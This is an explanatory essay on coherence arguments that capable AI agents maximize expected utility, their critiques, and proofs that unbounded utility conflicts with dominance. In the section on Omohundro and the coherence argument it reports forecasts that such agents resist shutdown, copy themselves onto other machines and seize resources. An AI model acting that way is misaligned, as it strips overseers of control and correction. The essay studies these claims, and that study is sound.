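# Coherence arguments for expected-utility AI and the impossibility of unbounded utility

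## Utilities, gambles and the St Petersburg game

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The rule is to score how good each possible outcome is, weight each score by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. AI safety researchers use this rule to model how a highly capable AI agent would behave, mainly because of the coherence argument. An agent that breaks the rule can be led through a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. The conclusion is that capable agents will, or at least should, follow the rule.

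Other work in decision theory concerns agents that maximize expected utility and whose utilities have no upper limit. Several impossibility theorems show that such agents violate the same coherence standards once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. Both lines of work use the same few terms, and the theorems all build on the St Petersburg game, a coin game from the early eighteenth century.

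### Preferences and expected utility

An outcome is one way things could turn out, specified in every respect the agent cares about. A gamble, also called a "lottery" or "prospect", assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure thing is a gamble that gives one outcome probability 1. A preference is a comparison between two gambles in which the agent either ranks one above the other or is indifferent. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and the expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

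Expected-utility choices depend on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

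John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained in 1944 where such numbers could come from. They started with an agent's preferences between gambles and worked out which conditions, or axioms, those preferences must meet for the agent to count as a maximizer of expected utility. There are four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
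- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a mixture of B with some third gamble is at least as good as the same mixture of A with that third gamble. What the two mixtures have in common makes no difference.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. This describes the agent's preferences, and the agent need not calculate utilities or represent them internally. The theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

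All of the axioms have been criticised, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) collects the standard objections. Completeness holds trivially if "preference" just means whatever the agent picks, since the agent must pick something. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgement about which option is better. Completeness is then far less obvious, because someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Independence conflicts with choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed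 from both sides, so under Independence the ranking should not change. Continuity seems too demanding when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars, although people do accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Continuity also lets us turn a ranking into a numerical scale. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4, and this scale fits the traveller's preferences equally well. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to every utility, never changes which of two gambles has the higher expected utility.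 Preferences determine a utility function except for these two changes.

### What "twice as good" means

The unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the ratio of two utilities is meaningless. The same is true of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius as a number, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The impossibility theorems still rely on one outcome being twice as good as another, and this has to be defined using preferences alone.

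The philosophers Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, supply one by fixing a baseline and flipping a coin. Let the baseline be staying home, and suppose the agent likes a trip to the park better than that. A trip to the aquarium is twice as good as the park, relative to staying home, if the agent is indifferent between the park for certain and a fair coin flip that leads to the aquarium on heads and leaves the agent at home on tails. If the agent likes the coin flip at least as much as the park, the aquarium is at least twice as good. In terms of utility, the condition is

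u(park) ≤ ½ u(aquarium) + ½ u(home),

and rearranging gives

u(aquarium) − u(home) ≥ 2 × (u(park) − u(home)).

A new unit multiplies both sides by the same factor and a new zero point cancels in the subtractions, so the comparison holds on every permissible scale, but it depends on the baseline. If home, park and aquarium have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the aquarium is twice as good as the park relative to home. Relative to a day in bed with flu, which has utility −1, the park is 2 units better and the aquarium 3 units better, so the aquarium is only 1.5 times as good as the park.

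Utility is bounded if it never rises above some fixed ceiling or falls below some fixed floor. An agent with bounded utility can still want more of everything. Suppose an agent values x dollars at x/(x + 1000). A thousand dollars then has utility ½, and a million has about 0.999. Each extra dollar adds utility, but no sum reaches 1. Relative to having nothing, no amount of money is twice as good as a thousand dollars for this agent, because that would require a utility of 1.

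Unbounded preferences contain an endless sequence of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the last relative to a fixed baseline. An agent that values money in proportion to its amount has such preferences, with the sequence $2, $4, $8 and so on. An agent for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before also has them if total utility grows without limit. For example, if the utility of money is its square root, the sequence is $4, $16, $64 and so on, because quadrupling the money doubles its utility.

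### The St Petersburg game

The St Petersburg game combines a sequence like this into a single gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives a prize worth 2 if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on, doubling with each further flip.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2ⁿ |
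| Prize | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |
| Probability × prize | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many results, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … passes every finite number. But the player has a three-quarters chance of winning no more than 4.

Russell and Isaacs show that the full game is worth more than any prize it can pay, without summing an infinite series. They imagine a bidder, Lin, who values money linearly, and a shortened game that ends after n flips and pays nothing if heads has not appeared by then. The shortened game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of n. The full game pays the same if heads arrives within n flips and more if it arrives later. It is therefore better by statewise dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.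 So the full game is worth more than n, however large n is. For example, it is worth more than a prize of 2²⁰, a little over a million, because the game cut off at two million flips is already worth more than that.

Lin also cannot price the game at something she values above every finite sum, such as a priceless artwork or true love. The game is certain to pay a finite sum, so keeping the artwork is sure to turn out better than swapping it for a ticket. Every sure thing she might offer is therefore worth either less or more than the ticket, which has no fair price. Russell and Isaacs distinguish this from merely lacking a coin of the right value. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and although no such coin exists, one could add it to the list of outcomes. No added outcome could match the St Petersburg ticket, even if utilities may take values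 from a more exotic number system.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version of the game with a die in a letter of September 1713, and Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The game is named after the St Petersburg journal in which Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both answered that money has diminishing value. Cramér used the square root of the sum won, which makes the game worth about 2.9 coins if the prizes start at 1 coin. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm. Both answers work when the money prizes double, but they fail if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the diminishing value, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. With prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on, each possible outcome again adds 1 to the expected utility of Cramér's player, so the total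 is infinite. Modern versions therefore state the prizes directly in units of utility.

Cramér also suggested that beyond ten or twenty million coins, more money makes no difference to a sensible person. Menger's point does not refute this proposal. If the ceiling is 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, the first 24 results still add 1 each. All the later results together have probability 1/2²⁴ and count as 2²⁴ coins each, which adds 1 more, so the game is worth 25. Faster-growing prizes only reach the ceiling sooner, and no game can be worth more than the ceiling.

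### Infinite value, unbounded value and infinite gambles

Three different ideas involve infinity here, and each can occur without the others. One is an infinitely good outcome. The usual example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is Pascal's Wager, in which eternal life with God is worth any finite sacrifice at any positive probability. In the coin-flip example above, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park if the agent would give up a certain trip to the park for any positive chance of the aquarium, even one in a billion, and otherwise stay home. This violates Continuity, since no probability of the aquarium makes the agent indifferent between that gamble and the park. It can happen with only three outcomes, as in Russell and Isaacs's example of Maggie, who compares gambles by their chance of the aquarium and looks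 at the chance of the park only to break ties. No ordinary real-valued utility function fits her preferences, even though they involve no endless sequence of doublings.

Outcomes can get better without limit even if no single outcome is infinitely good. Days in heaven might be an example, if each is as good as the last and the number of days is always finite. An agent with these values can satisfy Continuity as long as it ranks only gambles with finitely many outcomes. The St Petersburg entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that utility must be bounded because Continuity excludes infinite value, but that inference requires the agent to also rank gambles such as the St Petersburg game. An agent that values dollars linearly satisfies all four axioms over finite gambles, and its utility has no upper limit.

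A gamble with infinitely many outcomes also causes no problem by itself. If utility is bounded, every such gamble has a finite expected utility, and many do even when utility is unbounded. For example, if a coin is flipped until it lands heads, as before, but the prize is worth 1 if heads comes on the first flip, 2 on the second and 3 on the third, the prizes still grow forever, yet the expected utility is ½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. The St Petersburg game combines unbounded utility with infinitely many outcomes. Each prize has finite utility, but the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, so the expected utility is infinite.

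Coherence arguments conclude that capable AI agents will or should maximize expected utility. The axioms behind these arguments cover finite gambles and allow utility to be unbounded. The question is whether extending the same standards to infinite gambles forces an AI's utility to be bounded, and whether the agents people actually train ever face a gamble where this matters.

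## The argument that capable AI agents will maximize expected utility

The coherence argument runs from two premises to a conclusion:

- Theorems connect expected utility with dominated strategies. Unless an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, a plan of choices that is sure to turn out worse than another plan it could have followed.
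- Sufficiently capable AI agents do not follow dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently capable AI agents therefore choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

An agent can maximize expected utility without representing a utility function internally. Writers who accept the argument's conclusion usually also predict that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off, which is why the argument became part of the case that advanced AI is dangerous.

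### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in a series of talks and papers in 2007 and 2008. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described a rational agent as one with a utility function over possible futures and a set of probabilities that it updates as evidence comes in. He claimed that an agent that does not behave as if it had both can lose resources and get nothing in return. He applied this claim both to cases where the odds are known, as in roulette, and to cases where people disagree about them, as in a horse race.

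*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann's theory describes, and that they develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers take special care. Nobody has to program this behaviour. It follows from the goal of winning at chess, since the robot can't win games while it is switched off.

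Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that agents face pressure toward consistent preferences because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up somewhere better. Business rivals and competing species look for such flaws to exploit, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only those that somebody is already exploiting. An AI that inspects its own code can also search for flaws that nobody has found yet, and it has a reason to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

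The best-known version is the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky asks why an AI would use expected utility, since its popularity in textbooks is no reason for a machine to adopt it. He answers with examples in which an agent with inconsistent preferences throws away something it wants. He says that many theorems have this form and that expected utility is the only framework supported by so many. In a note he concedes that his examples are informal arguments that such theorems ought to exist, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument.

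### Two money pumps

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. Yudkowsky charges a cent for only one swap, but a seller could charge for all of them:

| Swap | Diner gives up | Diner receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mushroom | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| 2 | Pineapple | Onion | 2 cents |
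| 3 | Onion | Mushroom | 3 cents |

If each preference is worth at least a cent to the diner, the diner accepts every swap and ends up with the original slice and three cents less. A hundred rounds would cost three dollars. The diner would have been better off refusing every swap. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. Any consistent ranking of the three would stop the loss, so the pump doesn't show which topping the diner ought to like best.

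A diner who knows all the offers in advance can escape this pump. Suppose the seller makes each offer only if the diner accepted the one before. The diner can foresee that accepting the onion slice would lead to paying again to swap it for mushroom. Because the diner likes mushroom less than pineapple, the diner stops at pineapple, having paid one cent for a slice they prefer to the first. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments meant to work even on agents who know every offer in advance.

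Yudkowsky's other pump targets violations of Independence, using a simplified version of Allais's gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If nothing has utility 0, the two preferences require

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m) and 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m),

and doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

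To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings. Setting A pays $1 million and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, but a coin toss comes first, and on heads the player gets nothing at either setting. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another cent to move it back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have saved two cents on tails and one cent on heads.

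### Forecast and design advice

People use these money pumps to support two different claims. One is a forecast that training, competition or self-improvement will produce agents that maximize expected utility. The other is advice that people should maximize expected utility when they build agents or make decisions themselves. Yudkowsky draws both conclusions. Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, which is closer to advice. Even a proof that cyclic preferences are irrational would not show that machine learning removes them, so the forecast also depends on there being some process that does.

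*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that introduces mathematicians to the field, gives two possible reasons why capable AI agents would maximize expected utility. The first is that competition may weed out agents that pay to end up back where they started. The second is that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so gives training an explicit objective. But Levine adds that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, especially when its surroundings differ from those it trained in. Showing that the agent's own preferences are as consistent as the training objective would therefore take a further argument.

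The advice is easier to defend when the designer already knows what the agent is for. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about the number of lives saved. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could save more lives with less money. Spending at a consistent price per life avoids this waste, but the example assumes that only the number of lives saved matters. The advice gives much less guidance to a designer who is unsure what the agent should want.

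### What the theorems establish

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems in the coherence argument do not exist. He went through the results that people usually cite and found none showing that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. The main ones are:

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | The agent's preferences meet the four axioms | The agent ranks gambles by expected utility |
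| Savage | The agent's preferences meet a similar list of axioms, with no probabilities given in advance | The agent acts on some set of probabilities and some utility function |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent's beliefs break the rules of probability | The agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss |
| Cox | The agent's degrees of belief meet certain conditions | Those degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
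| Complete class theorem | The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and its policy is undominated | The policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, assumes its axioms, so it cannot be a reason to accept them. It also doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss, but they concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, because it connects undominated policies with expected utility. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, and those are two of the four axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

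The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that the agent can randomize and that it judges its own randomizing by expected value. Suppose an agent that values dollars linearly can pay $1 to bet on either side of a coin, and a correct bet pays $3. Neither bet dominates refusing, since each loses $1 if the coin lands the other way. But refusing never maximizes expected utility. Whatever the probability of heads, one side has a probability of at least ½, and betting on it has an expected gain of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. To show that refusing is a mistake, we have to let the agent pick its side at random, with equal probability. A random pick has an expected gain of $0.50 however the coin lands, which beats refusing.

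The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that Thornley was asking too much of a summary, since a plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions. Shah thinks people had in mind a real theorem, that an agent with complete and transitive preferences maximizes expected utility or risks a dominated strategy. Thornley answered that the missing conditions are a large part of the conclusion. The two agree about the mathematics, so the more important question is whether capable agents would have complete preferences.

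### Incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are incomplete if there is a gap between some pair of options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes gaps from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar payments will prefer whichever one is raised to eleven dollars. But someone with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

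The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A − $1 the egg and a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A − $1, but has no preference between A and B, or between A − $1 and B.

1. The agent has A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent does not prefer A, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers to swap B for A − $1. The agent does not prefer B, so it may accept again.

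If the agent accepts both swaps, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, and it would have been better off refusing them.

Unlike the pizza diner, who preferred the new slice at every step, the egg owner can make each swap but doesn't have to. Thornley points out that the agent can therefore avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it keeps B, which is not worse than A, and refuses A − $1.

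Thornley also argues that this policy never makes the agent choose an option it likes less, as long as it knows the offers in advance and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but X is worse than A, so the policy rules out X and leaves Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. An agent that knew the offers in advance would have seen that both were worse than A and kept A.

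No utility function fits this agent. If A and B had the same utility, and B and A − $1 had the same utility, then A and A − $1 would also have the same utility, but the agent prefers A. Thornley thinks Omohundro missed this possibility by treating the absence of cycles as if it were Transitivity. The agent's preferences contain no cycle, because its only strict preference among the three options is for A over A − $1. Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so incomplete preferences also affect the case for those axioms.

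Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent will have no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy objects to the swap that would cost it a dollar.

Other critics point out that, under this policy, the agent fills in its preferences as it trades. After swapping the egg for the album, it acts as if the album were at least as good as the egg. Over a long series of trades, it may look like an agent that picked a utility function at random and then stuck to it.

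Chance events make this criticism stronger. Suppose a coin is tossed, and the agent chooses between the egg and the album plus $1 on heads, or between the egg plus $1 and the album on tails. The agent's preference gap allows it to take the egg on heads and the album on tails. But if it took the album plus $1 on heads and the egg plus $1 on tails, it would have the same even chance of the egg or the album and would be a dollar richer either way. Thornley's policy does not help, because the agent has not turned anything down before the coin lands.

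This plan is a worse gamble, but it is not sure to turn out worse, since on heads the agent has no preference between what it gets and what it could have had. Thornley replies to such cases that chance can leave any agent, even one with complete preferences, with less than different choices would have brought. That is true of bad luck, but here the agent can see before the toss that another plan is better. It can avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan in advance. The remaining plans are to take the egg both times, take the album both times, or take whichever option has the extra dollar, and each is what some expected-utility maximizer would do. So the agent can keep its preference gap, but in this example it has to choose as an agent without one could.

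Researchers still disagree about the general case. John Wentworth has argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and Sami Petersen has argued that they need not.

If gaps in an agent's preferences do not make it exploitable, developers could create them on purpose, and Thornley proposes this as a way to build agents that let people shut them down. He does not conclude that agents with gaps would be safe or that trained agents will have them. He thinks ordinary training might well produce expected-utility maximizers for other reasons.

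*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the standard method of collecting preference data to align AI systems, in which people compare two answers and must always say which they prefer. Someone who finds the answers incomparable still has to pick one, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Complete preferences in such data are therefore weak evidence that the people themselves had complete preferences.

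### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

The argument assumes that every axiom has its own money pump and that capable agents will avoid being pumped. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts both. He points out that Continuity has no money pump. The closest case is an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however likely A was. If A minus a cent is still better than B, this agent will pay a cent to avoid any risk of C, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. The agent avoids a risk in exchange for its cent, so it has no guaranteed loss. An AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave like this, and Bales sees no reason to expect competition to remove such preferences.

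Bales also gives examples of successful organisations with exploitable preferences. Suppose a company board has three members who rank three plans as follows:

- Alice: Z, then X, then Y
- Bob: X, then Y, then Z
- Carol: Y, then Z, then X

By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's form a cycle, like the pizza diner's. Companies compete fiercely, yet many make decisions by majority vote, so either the cycles rarely cost them much or voting has benefits that make up for the losses.

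An agent with a preference cycle loses money only if somebody knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. An agent without any cycles can still lose money to people who lie to it, threaten it or understand the stock market better. Making an agent consistent also takes computation and developers' time. Levine calls the amount of computation a serious drawback of the expected-utility picture, since exact updating requires so much of it and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Developers could instead spend the time making the agent better at something else.

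Self-improvement, which is central to Omohundro's forecast, can work against consistency. If an AI with cyclic preferences builds a successor without a cycle, the successor must lack at least one of the AI's preferences. Suppose the AI prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to trade C for A, and the AI will see this as paying to make things worse.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he argues that people may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of an AI much more capable than they are, so it will look consistent to them. This is a reason to use expected utility as a model when we have nothing better, but it gives us little idea of how such an AI would act in untested situations. Bales ends with a weaker forecast, which fits the evidence better, that development will push agents towards expected utility, especially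 in situations they often meet and where somebody is likely to exploit them.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Shah also objects that, even if the conclusion is true, we learn nothing about what an AI will do from knowing only that it maximizes expected utility. If a utility function can score whole histories, every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, the diner who pays three cents to go round in a circle maximizes a function that gives utility 1 to the history in which the diner makes exactly those swaps and 0 to every other history. Levine notes a related problem with inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

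The pizza pump worked because we assumed the diner cared about the slice and the money but not about the swapping. Shah concludes that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals, and he thinks plausible arguments for this exist.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that powerful agents will care at least partly about the future state of the world. If the diner cares only about the slice and the cash they have at the end of the evening, we can't explain the circle as something they wanted. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that agents are under pressure to become coherent. An agent that pursues its goals inconsistently will fail by its own standards, which gives it a reason to become more consistent. This answers part of Shah's objection, but it applies only to agents that already have goals.

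We can also judge an agent by resources that most goals require. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, leaving her with 5 apples and 1 orange. As long as she wants more fruit rather than less, we can see that she has done badly without knowing how much she values an orange. Some history-based utility function would still make her trades perfect, but they lost her three apples. If we replace fruit with money, energy or computing power, we can predict that an AI that avoids dominated strategies will not waste these resources in ways that we could notice, though how it will use them depends on its goals.

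These examples involve three pizza toppings, an egg and an album, and three possible sums of money. Each has finitely many outcomes, so none counts against an agent with unbounded utility.

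## Proofs that unbounded preferences contradict dominance

In two short posts in 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proved that if an agent has unbounded utility, meaning that outcomes can keep getting better without limit, its preferences over infinite gambles must violate one of a few basic principles. The most important is dominance, the principle that replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better.

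Christiano assumed that philosophers already knew the result, and he wanted a simple statement of it. He had become unhappy with unbounded utility because he could not get coherent answers when he tried to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, or how bad an AI takeover would be, using a utility proportional to population size.

His proofs start from an agent's preferences between gambles and don't assume a utility function, so the contradiction can't be attributed to infinite expected utility. A < B means that the agent prefers B to A, and ½A + ½B means a fair coin flip between A and B, which may be outcomes or gambles themselves.

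### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano's simplest proof uses three properties:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers both A to B and B to A. It follows that the agent never prefers a gamble to itself.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is a baseline X0 and an endless sequence of outcomes X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on. The agent prefers a half chance of X1 to X0 for certain. It would also give up each outcome in the sequence for a half chance of the next one, with X0 if the coin lands the wrong way.
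- Dominance: if every part of one mixture is better than the matching part of another, and matching parts have the same probability, the first mixture is better. This holds even if there are infinitely many parts.

The numbers in X1, X2 and X4 are only labels, meant to suggest how good the outcomes are. The second property is that X1 < ½X0 + ½X2, X2 < ½X0 + ½X4 and so on. These are the coin-flip comparisons used earlier to define "twice as good", except that each outcome must now be more than twice as good as the last.

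Now take a version of the St Petersburg game,

G = ½X0 + ¼X1 + ⅛X2 + 1/16 X4 + …

and replace each outcome with the coin flip that the agent prefers to it:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in G | X0 | X1 | X2 | X4 |
| Replacement | ½X0 + ½X1 | ½X0 + ½X2 | ½X0 + ½X4 | ½X0 + ½X8 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new gamble is better than G. But the new gamble gives X1 a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, X2 a probability of ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and X4 a probability of 1/16. X0 appears in every column, with a total probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. These are the same probabilities as in G, so the agent prefers G to G, which Antisymmetry rules out.

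We can check this with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The outcomes in G contribute 0, ¼, ¼, ¼, … to its expected utility, and their replacements contribute ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, …. The swap adds one quarter to an endless list of quarters, which leaves the list as long as before. Only the first replacement is a strict improvement here, because the later ones are worth the same as the outcomes they replace. For example, a half chance of 2 is worth as much as 1 for certain. If we skip every second prize, the utilities become 0, 1, 4, 16 and so on, and every replacement is an improvement, as Christiano's premise requires.

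There is no contradiction if the gamble is finite. With utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 4, the gamble ½X0 + ¼X1 + ¼X2 is worth ¾. The same replacements turn it into ½X0 + ¼X1 + ⅛X2 + ⅛X4, which is worth 1. The new gamble is better, and it contains a prize, X4, that the original didn't have.

Bounded utility also blocks the proof, because the sequence has to stop once an outcome is halfway from the baseline to the ceiling.

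The argument also works with probabilities other than one half. Suppose the agent would give up each outcome for a 90% chance of the next and a 10% chance of X0. We start with a gamble that gives X0 a probability of 10%, the next outcome 9%, the one after that 8.1% and so on. After the replacements, X0 has a probability of 10%, the next outcome has 90% of 10%, which is 9%, and so on, so the gamble is unchanged. Christiano notes that it is enough for each outcome to be 0.00001% better than the last.

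However, the proof needs a whole sequence of outcomes. Maggie, who prefers any chance of the aquarium to the park, has no such sequence, and she satisfies both Antisymmetry and Dominance. Dominance holds because making every part of a mixture better for her either raises the chance of the aquarium or leaves it the same and raises the chance of the park.

### Good and bad outcomes in turn

One could respond by giving up Dominance for gambles with infinite expected utility and treating any two of them as incomparable. Christiano therefore looked for a contradiction with a weaker principle, Weak Dominance, which compares a mixture only with a single fixed outcome X. If every part of the mixture is better than X, so is the mixture, and if every part is worse than X, the mixture is worse. An agent with a worst outcome but no best one can satisfy Weak Dominance by ranking every gamble with infinite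 expected utility above every outcome. The contradiction appears once outcomes can also get worse without limit.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because additional years of a bad life do not seem to get less bad. Christiano expects almost anyone who accepts unbounded utility to accept it for both good and bad outcomes.

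Consider outcomes X1, X−2, X4, X−8 and so on, which are alternately good and bad. Each is more than twice as important as the last, so a ⅓ chance of X−2 outweighs a ⅔ chance of X1, a ⅓ chance of X4 outweighs a ⅔ chance of X−2, and so on. Let

H = ½X1 + ¼X−2 + ⅛X4 + 1/16 X−8 + …

We can divide H into parts in two ways:

- Pair X1 with X−2, X4 with X−8, and so on. In each pair the good outcome is twice as likely, but the bad one is more than twice as important, so every pair is worse than X0. By Weak Dominance, H is worse than X0.
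- Leave X1 on its own and pair X−2 with X4, X−8 with X16, and so on. X1 is better than X0, and so is every pair, because the good outcome is now the more important one. By Weak Dominance, H is better than X0.

For example, if the utilities are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, the first pair is worth ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 3 = −⅓ and the next is worth −3. In the other division, X1 is worth 1, the first pair is worth −⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 9 = 1, and the next is worth 9.

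If the utilities exactly double in size, to 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, every pair is worth 0 in both divisions. Another proof uses this case and replaces Weak Dominance with a principle that Christiano finds even harder to give up, which he calls indifference to homogeneous mixtures. If an agent is indifferent between X and every part of a mixture, it should be indifferent between X and the mixture. For example, someone who is indifferent between ten dollars and each of a set of lottery tickets should also be indifferent between ten dollars and a ticket picked at random from the set.

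The first division consists entirely of pairs that the agent considers exactly as good as X0, so H is exactly as good as X0. In the second division, half of H is X1, and the other half is made up of pairs that are together exactly as good as X0. H is therefore a coin flip between X1 and something as good as X0, so it is better than X0. This step also uses transitivity and the assumption that a coin flip between a better and a worse gamble lies strictly between them.

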